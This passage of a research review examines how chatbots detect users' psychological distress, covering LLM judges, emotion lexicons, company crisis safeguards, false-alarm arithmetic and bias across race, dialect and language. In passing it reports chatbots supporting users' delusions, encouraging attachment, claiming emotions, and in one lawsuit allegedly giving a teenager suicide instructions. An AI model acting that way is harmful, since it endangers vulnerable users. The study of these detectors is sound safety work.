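As their design would suggest, the lists were usually right when they flagged a reply, but they missed between half and six-sevenths of the harmful ones. The perfect precision for manipulation is less impressive than it looks, because the reported percentages fit a sample of about 200 replies, of which the list flagged only 13. The percentages also suggest that the lists and the judge didn't score exactly the same replies, but that can't explain such large gaps in recall.

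The judge also has a serious weakness, because it flags many safe replies. About half of the replies in the test were harmful, so a precision of 0.68 with almost perfect recall means that the judge called about 46 of every 100 safe replies psychologically harmful, compared with about 3 in 100 for the list. A developer who replaced the list with this judge would catch nearly all the harmful replies but also interfere with close to half of the harmless ones.

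A second model can reduce the problem by reviewing the first one's verdict. Luo and Laban (2026) report in the published version of *DialogGuard* that this raised accuracy from 89% to 96% for discrimination, but only from 76.5% to 79.5% for psychological harm. They present the system as an aid to human reviewers, not as an automatic moderator. The data were single English exchanges on varied topics, so the error rates could be quite different in a long conversation with someone in distress.

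### An emotion lexicon inside the model

*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents GAUGE, a system designed with children in mind that uses a psychological dictionary. At each step in writing a reply, a language model assigns a probability to everything it could write next. GAUGE looks up these probabilities for words on the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a published list that links words to eight emotions, instead of counting the words in the text. A reply can therefore get a high risk score without containing any words from the lexicon, if the model came close to using such words.

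The method has two stages. First, GAUGE averages the logarithms of these probabilities over a whole reply, which gives a list of numbers, z, with one entry for each word in the lexicon. It does this for many dialogues that people have labelled safe or harmful, and adjusts a set of weights, λ, towards the z of harmful replies and away from the z of safe ones. Then, for a new reply, it calculates how closely z points in the same direction as the weights:

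risk = (λ · z) ÷ (|λ| × |z|)

A value near 1 means the pattern of probabilities resembles the harmful examples. The model already computes the probabilities, so calculating the value adds only 2% to 3% to the running time.

On DiaSafety, a dataset of chatbot dialogues where the harm usually depends on context, the best version of GAUGE had an AUROC of 0.67. Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, had 0.59, and HateBERT, a model trained to detect abusive language, had 0.51. So GAUGE's emotion lexicon captured something that detectors of toxic language missed, though an AUROC of 0.67 is still weak. The F1 scores are less informative, because HateBERT ranked the dialogues no better than chance and still got 0.63, almost the same as GAUGE's 0.64.

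Park and colleagues also tested GAUGE and Llama Guard on 299 requests that are inappropriate for children. GAUGE missed 18 and Llama Guard missed 291. The test included only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often GAUGE would flag a child's homework question.

Park and colleagues acknowledge some familiar limitations. The lexicon's fixed vocabulary leaves out slang and emoji, and a sympathetic reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" might score as risky because it contains negative words. GAUGE also gives up much of the transparency that makes dictionaries attractive. An auditor can read the words and their weights but can't see why the model gave "hopeless" a high probability at that moment, and nobody can recompute the score from the transcript alone.

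### What chatbot companies use now

The companies mainly describe safeguards that use trained models. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it detects either, the site shows a banner that directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. In its protocol for these situations, Anthropic says the systems should also recognise users who want to help someone else.

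The target is so broad that the classifier doesn't have to decide whether the writer is personally at risk. Showing a novelist a helpline number does very little harm. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* lists one more kind of support, a short safety plan that users can write for themselves.

OpenAI relies partly on ChatGPT itself, which it trained to recognise expressions of self-harm, respond with empathy and refer people to hotlines, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). The article also reports that people at the company reviewed cases of potential harm to others. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a later feature that can alert a friend or relative. Alerting someone is much more intrusive than showing a banner, and Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that a small team of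 trained people reviews each situation first. The contact gets a message only if the team finds a serious risk, and doesn't receive the transcript.

Trained models have trouble with some of the same cases as word lists. The company Mpathic tested six leading models on 300 role-played conversations about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, designed by 50 clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reported in May 2026 that the models generally handled explicit risk well and did worse when the signs were subtle. They did worse still on eating disorders, which someone may present as fitness or self-discipline. Mpathic sells advice to the leading AI companies, so it has an interest in finding shortcomings, and newer models may have improved. But if the pattern holds, a list of explicit phrases would mostly catch the messages that chatbots already handle best.

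### Detectors aimed at the model's behaviour

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, looks for eight things a chatbot can do that might contribute to psychological harm, rather than guessing at the user's state. It argues that such harm depends on the person and may build up over many conversations, so a monitor can't observe it directly. Four of the eight are claims the chatbot makes about itself: that it is conscious, has emotions, has a body or has lived a human life. The others are encouraging attachment, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising unconditional agreement, and helping to violate someone's privacy.

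A detector that flags chatbot replies has to establish what the chatbot wrote, such as that it misses the user. A reviewer can check that flag by reading the reply, but cannot determine by reading whether the user is depressed.

To build the detectors, Akpinar and colleagues used test prompts to provoke the behaviours and collected 47,062 replies, which language models then labelled. The best-performing system has two steps. First, a simple classifier converts each reply into numbers that represent its meaning and picks out possible cases. Its threshold is low enough to catch at least 90% of true cases in the data used to set it. A language model then judges only those possible cases, three times each, and the system flags a reply if at least two of the three judgments are positive.

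| Detector | Precision | Recall | Reduction in calls to the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple classifier alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Language-model judge alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0% |
| Both in sequence | 0.86 | 0.76 | 73% |

These are averages over the eight behaviours, on replies that a human had labelled. All the detectors were weakest on claims of emotion. The sequence also did well on a small set of real conversations with delusional themes, where a human check confirmed 96.6% of its flags. On excerpts from Replika, a companion app, the figure was about 76%, with a wide margin of error. Role play caused some of the difficulty there, because the language-model judge often flagged the chatbot's stage directions, written between asterisks, as claims to have a body.

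How often the system would flag ordinary conversations is less clear. In a random sample of about 10,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT's models, the two-step system reportedly flagged 1.5% and the judge alone flagged 0.4%. These rates are hard to reconcile, because a system that needs the judge's agreement before it flags anything should not flag more than the judge alone. Neither rate is therefore a good guide to how many alarms a company should expect.

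Akpinar and colleagues found that flags clustered. In 705 conversations from the study of delusional themes, a reply that followed one flagged for encouraging attachment was about seven times as likely as the average reply to get the same flag. This supports adding up signals over a conversation. They stress that a flag isn't evidence that anyone has come to harm, and they haven't tested whether a cluster of flags predicts harm. A developer can still correct behaviour that has no good reason to occur, such as a chatbot claiming it had a childhood, without knowing whether it predicts harm.

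### When detection doesn't change the reply

A detector can correctly identify risk without changing how a chatbot responds. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,200 conversations in *Lost in Delusion* between six chatbots and users whose distress grew until they mentioned self-harm or harming others. Each simulated user appeared in two versions, one with a delusional belief and one without. The models recognised the distress about equally often in both versions, but they directed users to help up to 4.5 times less often when the delusion was present.

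With a delusional user and no special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, while the three smallest models did so in 53% to 61%. The users were simulated. A language model scored the replies, but its safety scores agreed well with those of human annotators.

Aquilina and colleagues also had the models assess the user's distress before replying, which is close to Kreindler's proposal to put psychological scores in the model's context without telling it how to respond. The assessment improved safety for users without delusions, but not for users with them. The models became significantly less likely to support the delusion only when they assessed the delusion itself and received guidance on how to reply. Even then, they directed users to help less often than when there was no delusion.

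The ChatGPT histories show a milder version of the same gap. People with higher PHQ-8 scores sought support in 11.3% of conversations, compared with 5.3% for the others. Yet in conversations about health, ChatGPT recommended a professional to both groups at nearly the same rate, 16.9% and 16.0%. This suggests that ChatGPT's referrals hardly responded to a difference visible in the logs. The rates don't show how many people it failed, because not every conversation about health calls for a referral.

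In the worst known cases, the signs were not hard to see. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes the death by suicide of a 16-year-old in California in April 2025, which led to the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI. The boy had exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot allegedly eventually gave him practical instructions. Even a short list of phrases would probably have matched some of those messages, but a match would have helped only if it had stopped the chatbot from giving the instructions or brought in someone who could help.

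Stopping the conversation is not always safe either. Morrin and colleagues cite research on psychotherapy and crisis lines, where an abrupt ending can interrupt someone's recovery from a crisis, and they want designers to test how a chatbot disengages instead of assuming that a refusal is harmless. For the same reason, they want evaluations to follow the person as well as the transcript, recording whether the system escalated when it should have, whether the person took up the support, and how they slept that night.

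## What weak correlations mean for false alarms and missed cases

Most studies of depression and word use report correlations, but anyone running a gate needs to know how many people it will wrongly flag and how many cases it will miss. Standard formulas can estimate these numbers from a correlation if the scores are roughly normally distributed. The results are approximate, but the correlations are so weak that a better approximation would hardly change them.

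### From a correlation to a ranking

Suppose that half the people in a sample are depressed, and that I-usage follows a bell curve with the same spread among depressed people as among the others. A correlation of r between depression and I-usage then corresponds to this difference between the group averages, in standard deviations:

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

The AUROC follows from d:

AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

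Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because the AUROC is based on comparing two random people, and the gap between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen’s d*, uses the same relationship in reverse.

| Source of the correlation | r | d | AUROC |
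| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tackman and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Edwards and Holtzman | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

If you pick one depressed person and one who isn't, the depressed person will use "I" more often about 56 or 57 times out of 100.

The formula for d treats depression as a yes-or-no property, but questionnaires measure it on a scale. Salgado warns that splitting a scale into two groups weakens the correlation. If symptoms also follow a bell curve, a split at the median lowers the two AUROCs to about 0.55 and 0.56. If only the top 10% count as depressed, the AUROCs return to about 0.56 and 0.57, because the cases are then more extreme.

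The designers still have to choose a threshold. This table is based on a correlation of 0.13, with z-scores calculated relative to people without depression.

| The gate fires if | Depressed people flagged | Others flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z is above 2 | 4% | 2% |
| z is above 0.84 | 28% | 20% |
| z is above −0.58 | 80% | 72% |

None of the gates in the table would be useful. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company was adjusting thresholds because a classifier sometimes underestimated how serious content was. Adjusting thresholds can work well when a classifier ranks cases far above non-cases, but with I-usage, a lower threshold catches more depressed people mainly because it flags more people overall, whether or not they are depressed.

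### The same classifier in a different population

The ChatGPT-history classifier used many LIWC categories and did slightly better than this, with an AUROC of 0.591. Its sensitivity was 48.7%, and it wrongly flagged about 184 of the 571 people below the PHQ-8 cutoff, for a specificity of about 68%.

A quarter of the participants were true cases. To estimate precision in another population, let b be its base rate:

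precision = (sensitivity × b) ÷ (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

At a base rate of 10%, about 14% of the users the classifier flags would have symptoms (0.0487 ÷ (0.0487 + 0.288)). Among 1,000 users, it would find 49 of the 100 with symptoms and wrongly flag 288 others.

This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population. They may change if people there have different symptoms or use the chatbot for different things, and they can also differ between groups of users.

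The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is a quicker way to compare gates. An alarm multiplies the odds that someone is a true case by this ratio. Here it is 0.487 ÷ 0.32, or about 1.5, so an alarm raises odds of 1 to 9 to roughly 1.5 to 9.

Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculate the likelihood ratio a test would need when only 1% of people are true cases. It would need a ratio of 11 for 10% precision, 33 for 25%, and 99 for 50%. The machine-learning models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed had access to health records, and their pooled ratios were 6.5 to 9.9.

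Spittal and colleagues also calculated the precision that a ratio of 10 would give in different populations. It would be 0.1% for predicting suicide within a year in the general population, but 66% for predicting repeat self-harm among people who had just left hospital after harming themselves. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a precision that a developer quotes without the base rate.

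### Rare crises

Open signs of suicidal planning are much rarer than depression. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Imagine a gate with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, far better than the classifier in the ChatGPT histories. Among 100,000 weekly users:

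| | Signs of planning | No such signs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate fires | 120 | 19,970 | 20,090 |
| Gate stays quiet | 30 | 79,880 | 79,910 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 120 of the 20,090 alarms, or 0.6%, would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the gate would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI says these conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially, and the figure leaves out people who are planning suicide but don't mention it. Even if the true rate were ten times as high, the gate's precision would be under 6%. Precision would be lower if the gate screened single messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and at that rate about 0.2% of the gate's alarms would be correct.

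Some real guardrails perform no better than this hypothetical one. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested three guardrails on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described some kind of mental health crisis. They then projected each guardrail's precision at a base rate of 2%. The last column uses the same formula with a base rate of 0.15%.

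| Guardrail | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 99.2% | 72% | 16% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 41.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 39% |
| NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail | 75.9% | 75.6% | 6% | 0.5% |

Verily employs most of the researchers. The test was fairly easy because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, while the safe ones were about things like appointments and insurance. On 794 messages from another dataset, the Verily filter's specificity fell to 85.9%, which would lower its precision at a 2% base rate from 72% to about 12%. OpenAI's specificity is based on a single false alarm in 900 safe messages, so its precision is very uncertain. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best models will raise too many false alarms to work without human oversight.

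High precision is possible when a detector is very accurate and cases aren't too rare. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, without knowing how a language-model judge had rated them. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so its precision was 55% at a base rate of 1%. With only six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker, but the test used real conversations in their natural proportions.

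A gate that tries to predict an event within hours or days faces an even lower base rate. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) models predictions of suicide among people who have just left a psychiatric hospital, assuming 56% sensitivity and 79% specificity. It estimates about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction when the prediction covers a year, and about 4,600 when it covers a single day. In Alex Pokorny's 1983 study, discussed in *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017), 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were wrong, and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group.

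### How much text a gate needs

So far, these calculations have treated each score as if chance had no further effect on it. In a short message, chance can easily hide the difference between groups. In the ChatGPT histories, the gap in I-usage between the two PHQ-8 groups was 0.55 percentage points, around a midpoint of 2.8%. If every word had an independent 2.8% chance of being a first-person singular pronoun, the standard deviation for a message of n words would be

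√(0.028 × 0.972 ÷ n)

For a 50-word message, the standard error of the pronoun rate is 2.3 percentage points, about four times the gap between the groups. The higher-scoring group would average about 1.5 pronouns per message and the other about 1.3, while a single extra "my" adds two percentage points to a message's score. A gate set at three or more pronouns would flag about 20% of messages from the higher-scoring group and 13% from the other.

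Pooling more text reduces this noise, but people also differ in how much they say "I" for reasons unrelated to depression. The ChatGPT histories imply a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points between people. If that spread stays fixed, more text has this effect:

| Words scored | Standard deviation from chance | d | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2.3 points | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.7 points | 0.27 | 0.58 |
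| 5,000 | 0.2 points | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Beyond 500 words, more text would barely improve the gate. Pronouns cluster more in real conversations than in this model. A message about an argument may be full of them, while a request to fix code may contain none, so 500 words of real conversation will often be less informative than 500 independent words.

In *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, Haber (2015) measured how stable people's LIWC scores were in samples of different sizes from Twitter, email, blogs and forums. Haber gives guidelines for the minimum amount of text and stresses tuning models to each medium. However, a stable score can still be a poor sign of depression.

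A gate could instead compare each person's messages with their own earlier ones, which would remove the lasting differences between people. But I-usage in two 500-word samples from someone whose habits hadn't changed would typically differ by about one percentage point by chance, nearly twice the gap between the groups. Longer samples would reduce that noise, but the person's mood may change again before enough text is collected. This approach would also require evidence that people's I-usage rises when they become more depressed, which a difference between people doesn't establish.

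### Adding a weak gate to a better one

Designers might accept that a word count can't work alone and add it to a stronger detector. Suppose the stronger detector has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and the word count performs like the one in the ChatGPT histories (48.7% sensitivity and 68% specificity). Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that when one is wrong about a person, the other is no more or less likely to be wrong about them.

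If either detector can raise an alarm, the system misses a true case only when both miss it:

sensitivity = 1 − (0.10 × 0.513) = 95%

false-alarm rate = 1 − (0.98 × 0.68) = 33%

If both have to agree, sensitivity falls to 0.90 × 0.487, or 44%, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.02 × 0.32, or 0.6%. Among 10,000 people, 100 of whom are true cases, the results would be:

| Rule | True cases caught | False alarms |
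| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong classifier alone | 90 | 198 |
| Either fires | 95 | 3,303 |
| Both fire | 44 | 63 |

The "either" rule produces more than 600 extra false alarms for each extra case it catches. Developers could do much better by changing the strong classifier's threshold. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves with equal spread, it could reach 95% sensitivity with a false-alarm rate of about 4.5%, compared with 33% for the "either" rule. It could also match the "both" rule's 0.6% false-alarm rate while catching about 80% of cases rather than 44%.

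Assuming independence favors the "either" rule, since a curt message gives both detectors little evidence. If they tend to miss the same people, the weak gate will catch fewer than five additional cases. The main problem remains with or without independence, because the "either" rule always produces at least as many false alarms as the weak gate alone, so its false-alarm rate can't fall below 32%. The "both" rule can't catch more than the weak gate's 48.7% of cases.

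Combining the two scores before applying a threshold, with less weight on the weaker one, would be more efficient. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves, the best combination has a separation of √(d₁² + d₂²). The strong classifier's d is about 3.34 and the weak gate's is about 0.33, so the combined d is 3.35. At the same 2% false-alarm rate, sensitivity would rise from 90% to about 90.3%, which hardly justifies adding another component.

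Using the word count as a first filter for a stronger classifier would save little computation. To pass on 90% of true cases, the filter would also have to pass on about 83% of everyone else.

Safety layers are more useful when each can detect many cases by itself. In Stamatis and colleagues' audit of 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a safety classifier had missed. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them, which shows that a second layer, here the chatbot's own response, can work when the first fails. The clinicians reviewed only conversations that a language-model judge had flagged, so the count excludes any cases the judge also missed.

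### When false alarms are acceptable

To find the lowest precision worth acting on, let B be the benefit of responding to someone who needs help and C the harm of responding to someone who doesn't. On average, responding to alarms does more good than harm when

precision > C ÷ (B + C)

At a precision of 0.6%, the benefit of acting on a true case has to be at least 166 times the harm of acting on a false alarm. A gentle check-in might meet that standard, but a police visit probably wouldn't.

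Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that low precision may not matter if being flagged is harmless and the response has other benefits. They cite an economic study of primary care in the United States, which found that a safety plan with follow-up phone calls could be cost-effective if only 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the figure was 1.7%. This is a good argument against rejecting every gate with low precision, but the calculation assumed a specificity of 95%. The gates with 68% and 80% specificity would flag far more people.

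A response that takes little effort, such as a check-in, may not need a gate at all. At a 10% base rate, about 14% of the people the ChatGPT-history classifier flagged would have symptoms, as would about 8% of those it didn't flag. The classifier therefore improves the decision only if the lowest chance of symptoms that justifies a check-in is between about 8% and 14%. If that threshold were 20%, a flag wouldn't justify sending a check-in to anyone, and if it were 5%, the chatbot should offer one to everyone. Nielssen and colleagues similarly want psychiatric services to give every patient an adequate standard of care.

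Even rare false alarms add up over many conversations. The typical participant in the ChatGPT study had about 105 conversations. If a gate wrongly fired in 1% of conversations, independently each time, about 65% of people with that many conversations would get at least one false alarm. Sehgal and colleagues warn that users may dismiss resource prompts that appear too often, and suggest showing them only when someone discloses much more than they usually do. People who learn to ignore a helpline banner may also ignore it when they need it.

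Some responses barely inconvenience the user, even when they are unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model that applied its safety guidelines more consistently. A user flagged by mistake would still get an answer, perhaps more slowly. OpenAI also lists break reminders for long sessions, which need little or no psychological scoring.

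For every million weekly users, the gate with 80% sensitivity and specificity would produce about 200,900 alarms a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 420 people working full time. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which presents a locally run model for judging chatbots' psychological safety, argues that a false alarm in triage requires only a second look from a human. That is reasonable for one alarm, but it understates the burden of review at this volume. Tired reviewers may start to dismiss real alarms, and each false one exposes a private conversation to a stranger.

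A weak gate isn't enough to justify responses that restrict people or tell others about them. Teismann and colleagues describe psychiatric patients labeled "high risk" who had trauma treatment postponed or their freedom of movement restricted. But about 95% of people with that label never die by suicide. A chatbot company that alerts a parent or calls emergency services can cause comparable harm.

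The harm from a missed case also depends on what the gate controls. If it only adds a check-in, the people it misses get the same replies they would have had without it. The danger is greater if a company assumes unflagged users are safe and reserves its most careful model for flagged ones. Teismann and colleagues report that clinicians typically do little to prevent suicide in patients labelled low risk. A company that made the same mistake with the classifier from the ChatGPT histories would give less careful replies to about half of the people with at least moderate symptoms.

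## Comparisons across race, dialect and language

The false-alarm estimates so far treat a gate's users as one population. But some groups may say "I" more often for reasons unrelated to mood, and depression may not change everyone's word use in the same way. If so, the gate's errors would differ between groups.

### Black and White Facebook users

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison by race in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. They recruited Facebook users in the United States and matched equal numbers of Black and White participants on age and gender. The 868 people in the final sample, 76% of them women, filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates, which the researchers scored with LIWC-22.

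In the full sample, people with more severe depression used more first-person singular pronouns and more negative emotion words, as in earlier research. But use of these pronouns rose with depression only among White participants. Black participants used them more than White participants overall, and at about the same rate at every level of depression. Pronoun use varied about as much among Black participants as among White participants, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the result.

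Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in some topics, which are groups of words that software identified as tending to occur together. In the whole sample, 23 negative topics correlated with depression. The correlation differed significantly by race for five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, which correlated with depression only among White participants.

The study found that the link between pronouns and depression differed between the groups, but it doesn't prove that Black users' pronouns contain no information about depression. With 434 people in a group, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.09, which is close to the pooled estimates of 0.10 to 0.13.

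Rai and colleagues also trained models to predict depression scores, using similar amounts of text from each group, and tested them on people whose posts the models hadn't seen. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual scores.

| Information used | Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words, phrases, topics and LIWC | White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
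| Words, phrases, topics and LIWC | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT | White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

The best model explained about 15% of the variation in depression among White users and less than 2% among Black users. In groups of this size, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. NIH's *Mining social media to learn how race influences depression descriptions* (2024) describes the models as performing well for White people, but this overstates their performance, since even the best model left about 85% of the variation in that group unexplained.

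Training a model on Black users' posts didn't solve the problem, so the first model's failure wasn't due only to never having seen such posts. The model trained on Black users even did better on White users than on Black ones. The training set included only a few hundred people, so a larger one might still reveal useful markers. BERT had the same gap, so a designer can't assume that replacing LIWC with a language model will remove it.

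Nobody knows why the groups differ. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in other words or in features of speech such as tone. They also cite research that describes an independent self-concept among European Americans and a dual one among Black Americans, so "I" may not indicate the same kind of self-focus in both groups.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting may explain the result. Facebook posts are public, and many people hide their feelings there because they fear being judged. Black users may have more reason to do so, because prejudice and discrimination can complicate what happens when they disclose a mental illness. The result therefore may not apply to chatbots, where people write more privately. But Aguirre and Dredze (2022), in *Using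 Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics*, trained models on private survey answers about sources of stress, and the models still performed differently across demographic groups.

Earlier, *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) found possible signs of the problem in LIWC categories that previous studies had linked to depression, including anger and swearing. In one dataset, depressed people and controls didn't differ significantly on either category in any demographic group. In another, they differed significantly only among White people. Such results are hard to interpret if some groups are much smaller than others, so the equal group sizes in Rai's study matter.

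### One threshold for two groups

A difference in average scores is enough to cause unequal false alarms. Suppose that scores in groups A and B follow bell curves with the same spread, and that designers calculate z-scores from people in group A who aren't depressed. In this invented example, people in group B who aren't depressed score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, and the gate fires at a z-score of 1.5.

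Suppose also that depression raises scores by 0.26 standard deviations in group A, as the larger pooled correlation implies, and has no effect in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-cases flagged | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| True cases flagged | 10.7% | 11.5% |
| Precision at a 10% base rate | 15% | 10% |

For every 1,000 people in each group who aren't depressed, the gate wrongly flags 67 in group A and 115 in group B. Flagged people in group B are also no more likely to be depressed than anyone else in that group, so a flag there isn't evidence of depression. The gate's sensitivity is slightly higher for group B, so a designer who checked only sensitivity would conclude that it worked slightly better there.

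### African American Vernacular English

Dialect raises a separate problem from race. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) has its own grammar, such as the "be" in "I be out every Friday", which marks a habit. Not all Black Americans use AAVE, and some people who aren't Black do. Rai and colleagues grouped people by race regardless of how they wrote, so their result isn't evidence about dialect.

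A word list can fail on a dialect simply because of spelling. "Iont" is a common way to write "I don't" in AAVE. "I don't feel like talking" has an I-usage of 20%, but "iont feel like talking" has an I-usage of zero unless someone has added "iont" to the list. The unlisted word still counts towards the length of the message, which lowers every other category score. In one collection of AAVE tweets, more than 18% of the terms weren't in a standard English dictionary.

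Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested how well software recognises emotion in AAVE. They scored 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area, posted between 2010 and 2014, for features of the dialect. Annotators then labelled the emotions in 875 of the tweets, about half of which had many such features. Only African American annotators who spoke AAVE decided the labels for that half.

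Of the seven models in the test, only the NRC Emotion Lexicon, the list that GAUGE also uses, was a dictionary. Dorn and colleagues didn't test LIWC. These are averages over the more common emotions for the lexicon and three of the other models:

| Model | Precision, all tweets | Recall, all tweets | Precision, AAVE | Recall, AAVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRC Emotion Lexicon | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
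| SpanEmo (based on BERT) | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa (trained on 27 emotions) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The lexicon missed about four in five emotions in both kinds of text. Its higher precision on AAVE doesn't show that it treated the dialect fairly, because precision also rises when more texts are labeled as containing the emotion. Only the labels from annotators who spoke AAVE counted for the AAVE tweets, and those annotators tended to identify more emotion than the others did.

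False-alarm rates are more informative, but Dorn and colleagues compare them only for the four most accurate models, none of which is a dictionary. SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made fewer such errors, but on AAVE it was still 2.8 times as likely to make them and missed joy four times as often. For Latimer, a version of GPT with extra training on more diverse texts, the ratio for anger was only slightly lower, at 2.6.

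Some of the gap may come from the labels, since only one or two people judged each AAVE tweet, while tweets in the other half had more than three judges on average. But the models also made mistakes because their anger ratings depended more on profanity than AAVE speakers' ratings did. In AAVE, "ass" can intensify an adjective, as in "some random-ass bar". A dictionary that counted swear words as signs of anger would probably make the same mistake.

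In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries can be less biased than trained models. They compared six tools on tweets, film reviews and interviews, counting expressions from a published dictionary of African American English. When they changed "I can't forget you" to "Cant fuhgit you", the toxicity score rose from 0.04 to 0.24 in Google's Perspective and from 0.03 to 0.76 in Detoxify, both trained models. The two tools based on word lists and rules, VADER and TextBlob, scored both sentences zero.

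Resende and colleagues attribute the difference to the word-list tools' handwritten rules, which don't absorb prejudices from training data. They also found that these tools' remaining bias was mostly at low scores, so a higher threshold might avoid it. But they didn't measure accuracy, and a tool that scored every sentence zero would show no bias while detecting nothing. VADER and TextBlob may have scored the two sentences equally because they detected no emotional content in either. A distress gate built the same way could raise few false alarms among AAVE speakers and still miss most of those who need help.

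### When speakers leave out "I"

In Italian, "sono stanco" means "I am tired", and the verb makes the subject clear without a pronoun. Chinese and Korean speakers also often leave out "I" when the context makes it obvious. In these languages, a pronoun count partly measures how often people state a subject they could have omitted. They may do so for emphasis or contrast, which may have nothing to do with depression.

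In *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2023) studied 789 users of Weibo, a Chinese social media site, who had each written more than 500 words in the month before they filled in a depression questionnaire. First-person singular pronouns weren't among the word categories they selected as the best predictors of the scores. The researchers suggest that depressed users often leave out the subject of a sentence, and that Chinese writers sometimes use "I" to express closeness to the reader, so the word doesn't always refer to the writer.

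Pronouns may still be useful in Chinese, since Wang and colleagues found more of them in depressed students' negative memories. But a designer can't assume that the English result holds in Chinese.

Translating the text first can also distort the word counts. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* used software to translate Korean interviews into English because no Korean version of LIWC was available. English sentences usually need a subject, so the software has to add one when the patient leaves it out, and the I-usage score then depends partly on how often the software adds "I". The researchers didn't check the accuracy of the translations.

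Words about content may be less affected by translation. Korean patients with more severe depression used more words about death, and a model based only on LIWC scores identified moderate to severe depression with an AUROC of 0.70. The classifier for ChatGPT histories did worse, but the Korean patients were answering a psychiatric interviewer's questions and spoke about 1,060 words on average.

In *Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder*, Trifu, Nemeș and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in I-usage between 62 Romanian patients with depression (median 5.2%) and 43 controls (median 5.6%). Romanian also lets speakers drop the pronoun, but the result may have other causes. The participants talked about something they enjoyed, and Tuck and colleagues found no link between depression and I-usage in happy stories even in English. The patients also had a median age 19 years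 higher than the controls and a median of four fewer years of education.

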